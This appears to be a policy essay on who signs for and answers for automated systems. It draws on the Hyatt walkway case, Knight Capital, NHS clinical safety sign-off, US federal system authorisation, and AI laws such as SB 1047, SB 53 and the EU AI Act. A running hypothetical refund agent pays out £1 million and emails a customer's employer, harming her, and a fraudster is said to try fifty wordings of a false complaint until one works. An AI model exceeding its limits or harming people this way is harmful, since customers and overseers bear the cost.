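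The National Bureau of Standards, which investigated for the federal government, concluded in 1982 that even the original connection design would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's code required. Doubling the load would reduce that to roughly 30%. As built, the walkways could support little more than their own weight. SGH, an engineering firm that the construction manager's insurer hired to find the cause, also concluded that they had been close to collapse from the start.

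Jack Gillum, the president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E., had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under his supervision, ran the project. A fabricator can look up a simple steel connection in a manual, but the walkway connection needed an engineer's calculation, partly because its failure would bring down the whole walkway. Duncan testified that he meant Havens, the fabricator, to design it. His drawings left out information about the loads and looked finished, so Havens assumed the connection was already designed, and nobody designed it.

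The engineers had several chances to catch the mistake. A G.C.E. technician asked Duncan about the change to two rods, and Duncan said it was "basically the same". An architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was, without doing the calculations needed to know. G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of such connections on the fabricator's drawings, but Duncan and Gillum approved the drawings without one.

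Then the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the entire atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that it had checked the suspended bridges and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel. Because G.C.E. was reviewing its own design, even an honest review would not have been independent.

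The state board filed its complaint in 1984. After 27 days of hearings and 442 pages of findings, it revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the appeal court upheld the decision in 1988. Gillum had argued that by custom an engineer could leave connections to the fabricator. The court replied that the seal made him responsible for them "whether he in fact designs them himself or not" (quoted in Rechtien, 2014, *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*). The duty was non-delegable, meaning that an engineer may give the work to someone else but still has to answer for whether they do it properly.

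Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, notes two other parts of the ruling. The engineers argued that their faulty design of the rods shouldn't count against them because the rods hadn't failed. The court answered that causation is irrelevant to professional discipline, although it matters in a negligence lawsuit. It also held that the care an engineer owes rises in proportion to the harm the design could do.

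### Accountability or a crumple zone

Gillum's case has some marks of a moral crumple zone. He lost his licence partly over errors that Duncan made. Havens, which had proposed the change, employed engineers who could have designed the connection. Rechtien suspects that the scale of the disaster affected the ruling, though it should have been irrelevant once the court had established gross negligence.

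I still think it was mostly accountability. The state found Gillum grossly negligent in his own right because he sealed the drawing without reviewing it or making sure someone else had. He ran the firm, so he could have ordered the calculation or held the drawings back. The pilots of Flight 447 had a little over four minutes with confusing instruments, while G.C.E. had more than two years between the change and the collapse. The calculation was ordinary engineering, and a competent engineer who did it would have found the connection was too weak.

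That suggests judging other signers by whether an honest and competent person in their position would have found the problem with the time, access and methods available. If the refund agent sent out £1 million in a night because nobody had set an hourly limit, the manager could have found the problem simply by asking whether there was a limit. If the agent emailed a customer's employer after 500 test conversations without a problem, perhaps nobody could have found the fault with any check that was practical for her.

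The collapse gives less reason to think that the seal prevents failures. Gillum and Duncan risked losing their licences, and they still didn't do the calculation. But one disaster can't show how many others the seal has prevented, since hearings are held only after something goes wrong.

### The attempt to license software engineers

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing in 1999 because it thought the idea premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. Critics within the ACM argued that the field had no settled body of knowledge to examine people on, so a licence might give the public unjustified assurance. In 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint project to define such a body of knowledge, which it saw as tied to licensing.

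Supporters went ahead with an exam. Ten state boards sent letters in favour, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that NSPE, two organisations of electrical and computer engineers and the Texas board developed the exam, and that candidates first sat it in 2013. Over five sittings, 81 people took it. Only 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it ended this one under that policy after April 2019.

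Part of the reason, according to IEEE-USA, one of the developers, was that candidates first had to pass the general engineering exam, which many competent software engineers had not studied for. Another reason, I suspect, is that hardly any employer or law required a seal on software, so the licence had little use. If so, the low numbers reflect low demand. They are weak evidence on whether licensed engineers would write safer software, because few projects ever tried using them.

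### Sealing work made with AI

Engineering boards have since had to decide what a seal means on a drawing that AI helped to produce, and they mostly treat AI as another tool. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that it needed no new rule because engineers are already responsible for what they seal. They must review the AI's output and must not use AI to take on projects outside their competence. Canadian regulators are moving toward the same position. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) supports "confident" use of tools that its members already have.

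In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considers an invented example. An environmental engineer whose mentor had just retired used AI to draft a groundwater report and checked the draft thoroughly against journal articles. The engineer also used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure, but checked those only briefly. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans.

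The ethics board accepted that the report was under the engineer's direction and control, but objected to the engineer putting the client's private data into the tool and leaving out technical citations. It found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans. The board compared the tool to an intern and said the engineer should set constraints beforehand, challenge the output, and accept it only once it meets professional standards. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI, but recommended considering disclosure where AI plays a large part.

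North Carolina's licensing board has the strictest of these rules. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to oversee all the input data and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. NCEES, in a position statement adopted in 2025, asks for independent checks before anyone implements an AI's output, and for a record of the methods and assumptions behind it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed this statement on to engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it is not law in Idaho.

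All of this guidance is easiest to apply when the AI produces something an engineer can inspect before anyone relies on it. The manager could reproduce any single refund decision herself by reading the complaint and the returns policy. But she has to sign before the refund agent has made any decisions, so she has none to inspect.

### How far the analogy carries over to an agent

| What the seal rests on | For a building | For the refund agent |
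|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The engineer takes part in the design and can change it | The manager can do this for the returns policy and the cap, but not for the model |
| A fixed design | A digital signature becomes invalid if anyone alters the drawing | Possible if the supplier lets the retailer stay on one version of the model |
| Codes | The city sets the required strength | An industry or regulator could set required limits and tests |
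| Known materials | Tests on steel predict how the next beam will behave | Nothing comparable for the model's behaviour |
| Safety margin | The structure is stronger than its expected load requires | Possible for payment limits, but not for the model's judgement |
| Independent review | People outside the design team check the drawings | Possible if an outside tester gets enough access |
| Refusal | The engineer has a duty to object, and others need her seal | Depends on the company unless a law protects her |

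By the engineers' standard, a manager who vouches for the model's behaviour is plan stamping, because she reviews a finished product that she didn't help design and cannot change. The supplier's engineers are better placed to vouch for it because they directed the training. They didn't write the rules the model learned, but that alone needn't disqualify them. A structural engineer doesn't arrange the crystals in a steel beam, but can vouch for the beam because tests on similar steel are a good guide to how it will behave.

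The analogy is weakest on safety margins. The strength of a steel beam varies within a narrow range, and a beam that holds 17 tonnes will hold 10, but an agent that handles a hard complaint correctly may still get an easier one wrong. The manager can use test results to estimate how often the agent fails, but can't double its judgement for safety as an engineer can double a beam's strength. Agents can also face deliberate attacks, which are rare against walkways. A fraudster can try fifty wordings of the same false complaint and keep the one that works.

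The limits around the agent are much more like steel. If the retailer can afford to lose £10,000 a day, the manager can ask the contractor for a daily payment limit of £5,000, which gives a safety factor of 2. The contractor can try to break the limit before launch. The limit works the same way however strangely the agent behaves, as long as the agent has no other way to send money.

The boards also let engineers divide responsibility. Under NCEES's rules, several engineers can seal one document if a note shows which subject each is responsible for. One engineer can take responsibility for coordinating a whole project if the engineer responsible for each technical part has sealed it. For the refund agent, the supplier could sign for its tests of the model, the contractor for the payment limits and the manager for the returns policy. Somebody would still have to sign for how the parts fit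 together. The fatal error at the Hyatt was in a connection that the engineer and the fabricator each thought the other had designed.

### The case for licensing AI engineers

The National Society of Professional Engineers argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It wants them to have proven qualifications and experience, and to take the same care with later upgrades as with the first launch. Some of this may need no new law. The model licensing law from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying already defines engineering to include the design of systems that could affect public health or safety. Designing an agent that opens valves at a waterworks might well fall under that definition, though designing one that issues refunds almost certainly wouldn't.

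I think the best argument for a licence is that it helps a signer who wants to refuse. If the law required a licensed signer, the company could not just pass the form to the manager's deputy, who would also need a licence and would risk losing it. A licensed signer can also tell her boss that the rules forbid her to sign, which is easier than saying she would rather not. And a licensing board can act on a false signature before anyone gets hurt, although in practice it may not hear about one until something goes wrong.

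The ACM's old objection applies with more force to AI agents than it did to ordinary software. An examiner can ask an engineer to calculate the load on a hanger rod, but no method exists for calculating what an agent will do. An exam on particular models would also go out of date quickly. In addition, many states exempt engineers who design a manufacturer's own products from licensing, so much of the technology that resembles an AI agent, such as the software in a car, reaches the public without any engineer's seal.

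A narrower licence would avoid some of these problems. Examiners could test whether a candidate can find a login that lets a supposedly read-only agent change records, design a spending limit that the agent can't get around, or tell when a set of test conversations is too easy. Those skills don't depend much on which model the agent uses. The licensee could then seal the permissions and limits and state on the same page that the seal doesn't cover the model's judgement, as some certificates for trading systems cover only the controls.

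## Certificates for trading systems, hospital software and government networks

Under the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, the chief executive of any American broker that sends orders directly to a stock exchange must sign a certificate every year. The broker's software may send millions of orders a day and nobody can list them in advance, so the certificate covers the limits around the software. In English hospitals a clinician signs for software that affects patients, and in US federal agencies a senior official signs for each computer system. These signers are in much the same position as the manager with the refund agent. Unlike an engineer who seals a drawing, they often had no part in designing what they sign for.

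### What a broker's chief executive certifies

The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of direct trading. The broker's systems must block any order that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as likely mistakes such as duplicate orders or orders at absurd prices. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) also requires a documented review of the controls at least once a year. The chief executive then certifies that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, says on its *Market Access Rule* page that the broker's periodic tests of its controls are the basis for the certificate.

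A bad trade doesn't make this certificate false, because a reasonably designed control can still fail. But the signer must judge what is reasonable, and the first case under the rule involved a firm that judged badly.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the program failed.

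An old feature of SMARS, called Power Peg, sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. It intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

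At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Senior staff saw a large position building up in account 33, but their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, and Power Peg started on those too.

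In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and was short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times Account 33's $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

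### What Knight's certificate said

Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error, that he hadn't noticed it, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. It still counted the certificate as a violation, because a firm can have processes without adequate controls.

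The word "processes" may have come from FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, which already required chief executives to certify each year that their firms had "processes" for keeping their compliance policies up to date. In a guide, the SEC told brokers that the new certificate was separate but that they could build on their existing FINRA procedure. The order against Knight doesn't mention this possible link.

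Correcting the certificate's wording would have made it false, because Knight's controls did not comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, and all of them believed the firm was compliant. Apparently nobody lied, so a penalty for lying would not have helped. The employees' belief rested on poor reviews. Knight's first assessment mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. Knight fixed that fault but didn't check whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

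In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, accept a censure and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. It charged only the firm, and neither the chief executive nor the eight employees paid anything under the order. Knight's trading loss was 38 times the fine, so the firm already had a much stronger reason to be careful than the rule could give it.

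Later cases were also brought against firms. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million over trading limits that the SEC considered too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the limit was 5 million shares per order. The limit would have passed a test of whether it blocked larger orders, but it could hardly have stopped any plausible mistake.

### The Clinical Safety Officer

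England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that deploys the software. Each requires a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the officer's task as giving "clinical sign-off" that people can use the technology safely in practice.

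The sign-off is based on two documents. The hazard log lists ways the software could harm a patient, the controls against each, and the evidence for those controls. For a note-taking tool, one entry might be that it leaves out a drug allergy and a doctor later prescribes the drug. The control might be that a doctor checks every note before filing it. The safety case argues, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular use. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own, because the risk also depends on its staff and its other systems.

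The officer's signature often certifies something narrower than safety in practice. In the *UK Core Hazard Log*, for example, the officer's approval of each version means that the safety information in it is accurate and appropriate. The approval has no fixed expiry date, but the hospital must reconsider the risks when the software is changed or retired.

Safehand, a consultancy that works with the standards, describes the officer's personal risk in two different ways. Its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) praises the "very personal sense of jeopardy" that a clinician's approval brings. But *The Clinical Safety Officer* says that the officer is not personally accountable for clinical safety and that top management always is. Both can be true, since clinicians can lose their registration for serious misconduct even if the hospital's board answers for the software.

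Enforcement has been weak. No central body checks whether hospitals comply with the current standards, and the law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since allowed for standards that bind both health bodies and software suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers only in future revisions. The law firm Bristows notes in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* that a manufacturer that breaches DCB0129 could lose the right to supply the NHS.

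For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests about software to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. The replies covered 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations reported on safety documents, 17.3% of deployments had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had neither. These figures count documents rather than harm, so some of the undocumented software may be safe and some of the safety cases may be poor. But they show that hospitals routinely use software without the required sign-off.

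Officers also have little time for each deployment. A follow-up study by the same researchers found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average, according to the summary in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. The average trust in the first study had 107 deployments, which leaves fewer than three working days a year per deployment. The real figure is probably lower, since most officers do the work alongside another job.

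### Sign-off for AI note-taking tools

Hospitals now apply these standards to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write a summary for the patient's record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells each organisation to assign a Clinical Safety Officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. It also warns that these tools can acquire new functions unintentionally, or because a user asks for something outside their purpose. For example, a doctor might ask a scribe for feedback on the consultation and get a suggested treatment, which a safety case for writing summaries would not cover.

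The guidance recommends restricting the form of the output and monitoring errors, but it relies heavily on clinicians to review every note. The officer is therefore approving a control that depends on clinicians' attention. Automation bias, which the guidance lists as a risk, could weaken this control without any change to the software.

Since January 2026, NHS England has kept a registry of AI scribe suppliers to help hospitals with their own checks. Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England does only a preliminary check that their submissions are complete, and it doesn't endorse any supplier. Whoever signs a hospital's safety case therefore can't treat a listing as independent proof that a tool is accurate.

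The regulator has also changed how it treats these tools. In June 2025, NHS England required any scribe that summarised consultations to have at least the lowest class of medical device registration, according to SSLMCs, which represents local family doctors. NHS England also warned that the local trust, the practice or "individual clinicians" would be liable for tools that broke its rules, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). On 29 July 2026 the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which says that some tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

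The Royal College of Physicians was concerned about how much this would leave to individual clinicians and trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported a similar objection, that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The DCB standards apply whether or not a tool is a medical device, so the hospital's own safety case now matters more for exempt tools.

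NHS England admits that the current standards, which date from 2018, don't deal adequately with AI. A consultation that closed in September 2026 asked whether the guidance should extend to AI and whether the standards should still require a Clinical Safety Officer. These questions may soon become more pressing. In its letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England expects scribes to develop more advanced functions, such as ordering medicines and tests. A scribe that did so without waiting for approval would be an AI agent. NHS England also advises hospitals in the letter to secure contractual rights to manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the model.

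### The official who accepts the risk of a government network

A US federal agency normally needs a signed authorisation before it puts a computer system into operation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the rules in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). The signer, called the authorising official, is a senior government employee who usually controls the system's budget or runs the work that depends on it. The official therefore has more power to fix a problem than the manager with the refund agent had.

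The official certifies that the residual risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the country is acceptable, not that the system is secure. A deputy can do the preparatory work but can't make this decision.

The evidence package has three main parts: a plan describing the system's controls, an assessor's report on whether they work, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. If a failure could do serious harm, the assessor must be independent. The official can authorise the system, attach conditions or refuse. She can honestly sign for a system with twenty known weaknesses, as long as the package discloses them and she has good reason to think the agency can tolerate them for now.

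For years, White House rules required agencies to reauthorise each system at least every three years, though a system can change a great deal in that time. Since 2016 the rules have encouraged continuous authorisation. The agency first completes a full authorisation and sets up a monitoring programme. The official then reviews the risk on an agreed schedule and after certain events, such as a break-in or a major change to the system. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced its own new scheme, which relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

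Continuous authorisation would suit an AI agent better than a signature every three years, since a supplier can replace the model in an afternoon. But continuous authorisation has no expiry date, so no one has to decide whether to renew it, and a busy official may receive a report every month without ever making a decision.

Expiry dates didn't work well at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. Its inspector general reported in November 2014 that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid one, and recommended that the director consider shutting them down. The agency kept them running, and in April 2015 its chief information officer extended the expired authorisations by memo. That spring the agency discovered that intruders had copied its files, including background-check records on 21.5 million people, and the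 director resigned in July.

The intruders had taken the background-check records before the inspector general's report came out, and better login security would probably have done more to stop them than a signed form, so it would be wrong to blame the theft on the missing signatures. The case does show that an expiry date has little effect if the agency can keep running the system anyway. The people whose records the intruders took bore much of the harm, and they had not accepted the risk either.

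### The three signatures compared

| | Broker's chief executive | Clinical Safety Officer | Authorising official |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature asserts | The controls comply with the rule, and the annual review took place | The safety information is accurate, and the software is safe enough for its planned use | The residual risk is acceptable |
| Evidence behind it | A documented review and tests of the controls | A hazard log and a safety case | A security plan, an assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses |
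| When it lapses | After a year | On no fixed date, but changes require a new review | On a set date, or when the official withdraws a continuous authorisation |
| Sanction | Fines and censure, in practice for the firm | Possible professional discipline, and loss of NHS sales for a supplier | No set penalty, though officials can lose their jobs |

### Whether certifying controls avoids the foresight problem

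Knight could have limited its loss without predicting that a technician would miss a server or that an old flag would restart Power Peg. A firm-wide limit connected to its order system would have stopped trading long before the loss reached $460 million, whatever the cause. When the SEC announced the case, Daniel Hawke, an official there, recommended asking what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. The manager can ask this about the refund agent by assuming it approves every claim and working out how much money it would pay out before something stopped it.

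A certificate that controls are "reasonably designed" can still hide gaps, because someone has to decide which failures the controls should cover. Knight's reviewers never considered a failure inside SMARS, and the chief executive then signed a general statement that gave him no reason to notice the omission. A statement with a numerical limit would have been harder to sign by mistake. If the form had read "Our systems will stop all trading before the firm's unwanted positions reach $50 million", someone would have had to look for a control that did this and would have found none.

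Numerical limits of this kind work for money but not for every harm. A hospital can't set a limit on how dangerous a missing allergy is, and a scribe's summary may look complete to a doctor who doesn't remember the allergy being mentioned. If a safety case relies on that doctor's review, she has to check a few hundred summaries a week for errors that the signer couldn't foresee. The authorising official is more candid, because signing means openly accepting that some risk remains. But the official can accept only the risks that somebody has found, and a long list of known weaknesses doesn't show how many are still unknown.

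Hospitals ran thousands of tools without a safety case, and the Office of Personnel Management ran eleven systems without a valid authorisation. In both cases, the software worked just as well without the signature. If the retailer sets an expiry date for the refund agent, the contractor should therefore build that date into the payment system, so that the agent can't pay anyone once the manager's signature lapses.

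## AI rules that put a named person behind a system

Few AI laws and guidelines require a signature. Some make a person responsible without one, others require a signature but penalize the company rather than the signer, and several bind only the company.

| Rule | What it asks of an individual | Who faces the penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, on the largest AI models | A senior officer signs a yearly statement of compliance | The company, and in early versions the officer too | Vetoed in 2024 |
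| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on the same kind of model | No signature | The company | SB 53 in force; RAISE due in January 2027 |
| California's AB 316, on lawsuits over AI | Nothing, but it removes an excuse | Whoever the court finds liable | In force |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Someone signs a declaration for the company, and trained staff oversee the system | The company | Duties start in December 2027 |
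| UK Senior Managers Regime, in finance | A manager takes reasonable steps to prevent breaches in her area | The manager and the firm | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A nominated individual answers for safety information | The individual and the company | Passed in 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Named people hold defined responsibilities | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in January 2026 |

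### The certificate that California dropped

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to guard against "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. By that summer the bill also required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly certificate, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

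The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety measures would fail to prevent them. An officer can do that honestly for a model nobody fully understands. But one of the duties she certified was to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the bill, this didn't mean certainty, but she would still have had to decide how sure she was about behaviour that no set of tests could fully reveal.

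Critics, including the startup investor Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how other people would misuse a model. Wiener replied that a mistake made in good faith is not perjury. He was mostly right, because perjury in California requires wilfully stating something the speaker knows to be false. However, the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as if she knew it was false, unless she actually believed it. An officer could therefore have committed perjury by swearing that a model was safe when she had no idea whether it was. She could have avoided that risk by swearing instead that her team had run certain tests and listing what they left open, as long as that was true.

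That seems like a good incentive, because it would have pushed signers towards statements they could check. But it probably wouldn't have reassured many engineers, since a person who faces up to four years in prison may not want to rely on a prosecutor's view of what she believed.

In August 2024 a committee of the state Assembly replaced the penalty of perjury with civil penalties for false statements. Wiener said these would still deter people from lying to the government. The final bill still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance and send it to the state's attorney general.

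Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. His veto message didn't mention the officer's signature, so it isn't evidence that he objected to personal sign-off.

### Laws that bind only the company

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A violation can cost the company up to $1 million, but no officer has to certify anything.

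New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Even that version didn't require those staff to sign a safety certificate, and its fines applied to the developer.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns inside the company. This helps someone under pressure to approve a model, but it doesn't give her the power to stop the release. It also wouldn't protect the manager at the online retailer, who works for a customer of the developer.

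AB 316, in force in California since January 2026, is more relevant to her employer. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the refund agent emails a customer's employer and the customer loses her job, the retailer can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to send the email.

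However, the law doesn't make the retailer liable. Defendants can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and they can argue that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 stops companies from treating the machine as the responsible party, but leaves the harder question of foresight to the courts. It also doesn't specify which person inside the company should answer for the agent.

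### The signature on the EU's declaration

On the supplier's side, the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring personal sign-off. Article 47 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or judge whether someone can repay a loan, to sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act and keep it for ten years. Manufacturers already sign similar declarations for toys and machinery.

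Annex V requires the declaration to give the signer's name, her job and the company for which she signs, and to state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". The company therefore takes on the responsibility, even though a named person signs. If the system doesn't conform, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets no penalty for the signer, although national laws, such as those on fraud, could still apply to her.

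The declaration covers risk management, training data, record-keeping, accuracy, security and human oversight, and few individuals could check all of that. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company can assess conformity itself. The signer may therefore be relying entirely on colleagues, as Knight Capital's chief executive was when he signed for controls that didn't comply. But inspectors can at least examine conformity before any harm occurs, because the declaration is a claim about documented requirements.

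The Act gives a different role to the people who oversee the system in use. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them.

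People in a moral crumple zone lack authority. An employer breaks the Act if it gives someone the title of overseer but no power to stop the system. Elish's pilots would have had a better case under such a rule, since it makes the organisation responsible for the overseer's training and equipment. However, an employer can still give an overseer formal authority and a stop button while making it clear that she should never press it.

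None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent would probably never be covered, because paying refunds isn't on the high-risk list, but a similar agent that decided who could buy on credit might well be.

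### Reasonable steps in UK finance

British banks and insurers have no AI statute of their own. They work under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority. The regime began with banks in 2016 because regulators had found it hard to hold senior bankers responsible after the financial crisis. Its certification part requires firms to confirm every year that certain staff are fit for their jobs.

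A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before she takes up her post, and she must have a Statement of Responsibilities that describes her area. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against her personally, but it must show that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. She must also follow conduct rules, which include taking reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under effective control. Penalties include fines and industry bans.

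Unlike personal sign-off, the manager's duty doesn't depend on a form, and it continues after launch. She can't avoid it by refusing to sign or by letting a deputy sign. A manager who approved a system carefully in January can still fail the test by ignoring complaints about it in March. If a bank used an agent like the retailer's to settle disputed card payments, the person who runs the customer-service team would probably be too junior for the regime. It would instead apply to someone several levels higher, who is more likely to have a budget and the power to delay a launch.

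The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regulators don't think firms need a new post for AI. Without one, the chief operations officer would often be in charge of the technology and the chief risk officer in charge of the controls. But the managers who run lending, claims or complaints stay responsible for what happens to their customers, whichever tools they use. In Addleshaw Goddard's view, none of them could safely disclaim responsibility by pointing to the technology department. A single agent could therefore involve four or five senior managers. Some overlap is useful, as the Hyatt walkways showed, but each manager may assume that another has checked.

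Older cases about computer systems give some idea of what reasonable steps are. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that a supplier was ready to run the bank's new IT system. Addleshaw Goddard infers from cases like this that a manager should think carefully about what an AI tool is for, what it depends on, how the firm tests and approves it, and how well it performs in use.

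The lawyers also describe a case that older precedents don't settle. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned her that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of technical limits that nobody can yet remove, and she puts imperfect safeguards in place. The average customer now gets an answer in two days instead of a month. In 95% of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and does serious harm.

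Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that she isn't personally culpable, but it considers the point open under the current rules. Under FCA guidance, the questions are whether her conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. Her decision was deliberate, although she didn't intend the harm.

The answer should probably depend on facts that the example leaves out. With 100,000 customers, 5% is 5,000 people. If the pilot had 2,000 cases and hardly any serious failures, she had good evidence that the rate was much lower, and something must have changed after launch. If it had 20 cases, a true rate of 5% would still produce no failures about one time in three, so she knew very little. How soon she noticed also matters. A manager who stopped the tool after the first 50 bad outcomes has a much better defence than one who learned of all 5,000 from a newspaper.

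### Parliament's demand for clarity

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* criticised the regulators for not doing enough about the risks of AI. It gave the FCA until the end of the year to publish practical guidance on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and on accountability, including the level of assurance senior managers must have to be considered to have done their job. The Committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and apparently also that worries about personal liability were slowing adoption.

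In April the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA rejected part of the criticism. They denied taking a "wait and see" approach and said that existing rules already covered AI (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). A Bank of England committee had also asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*).

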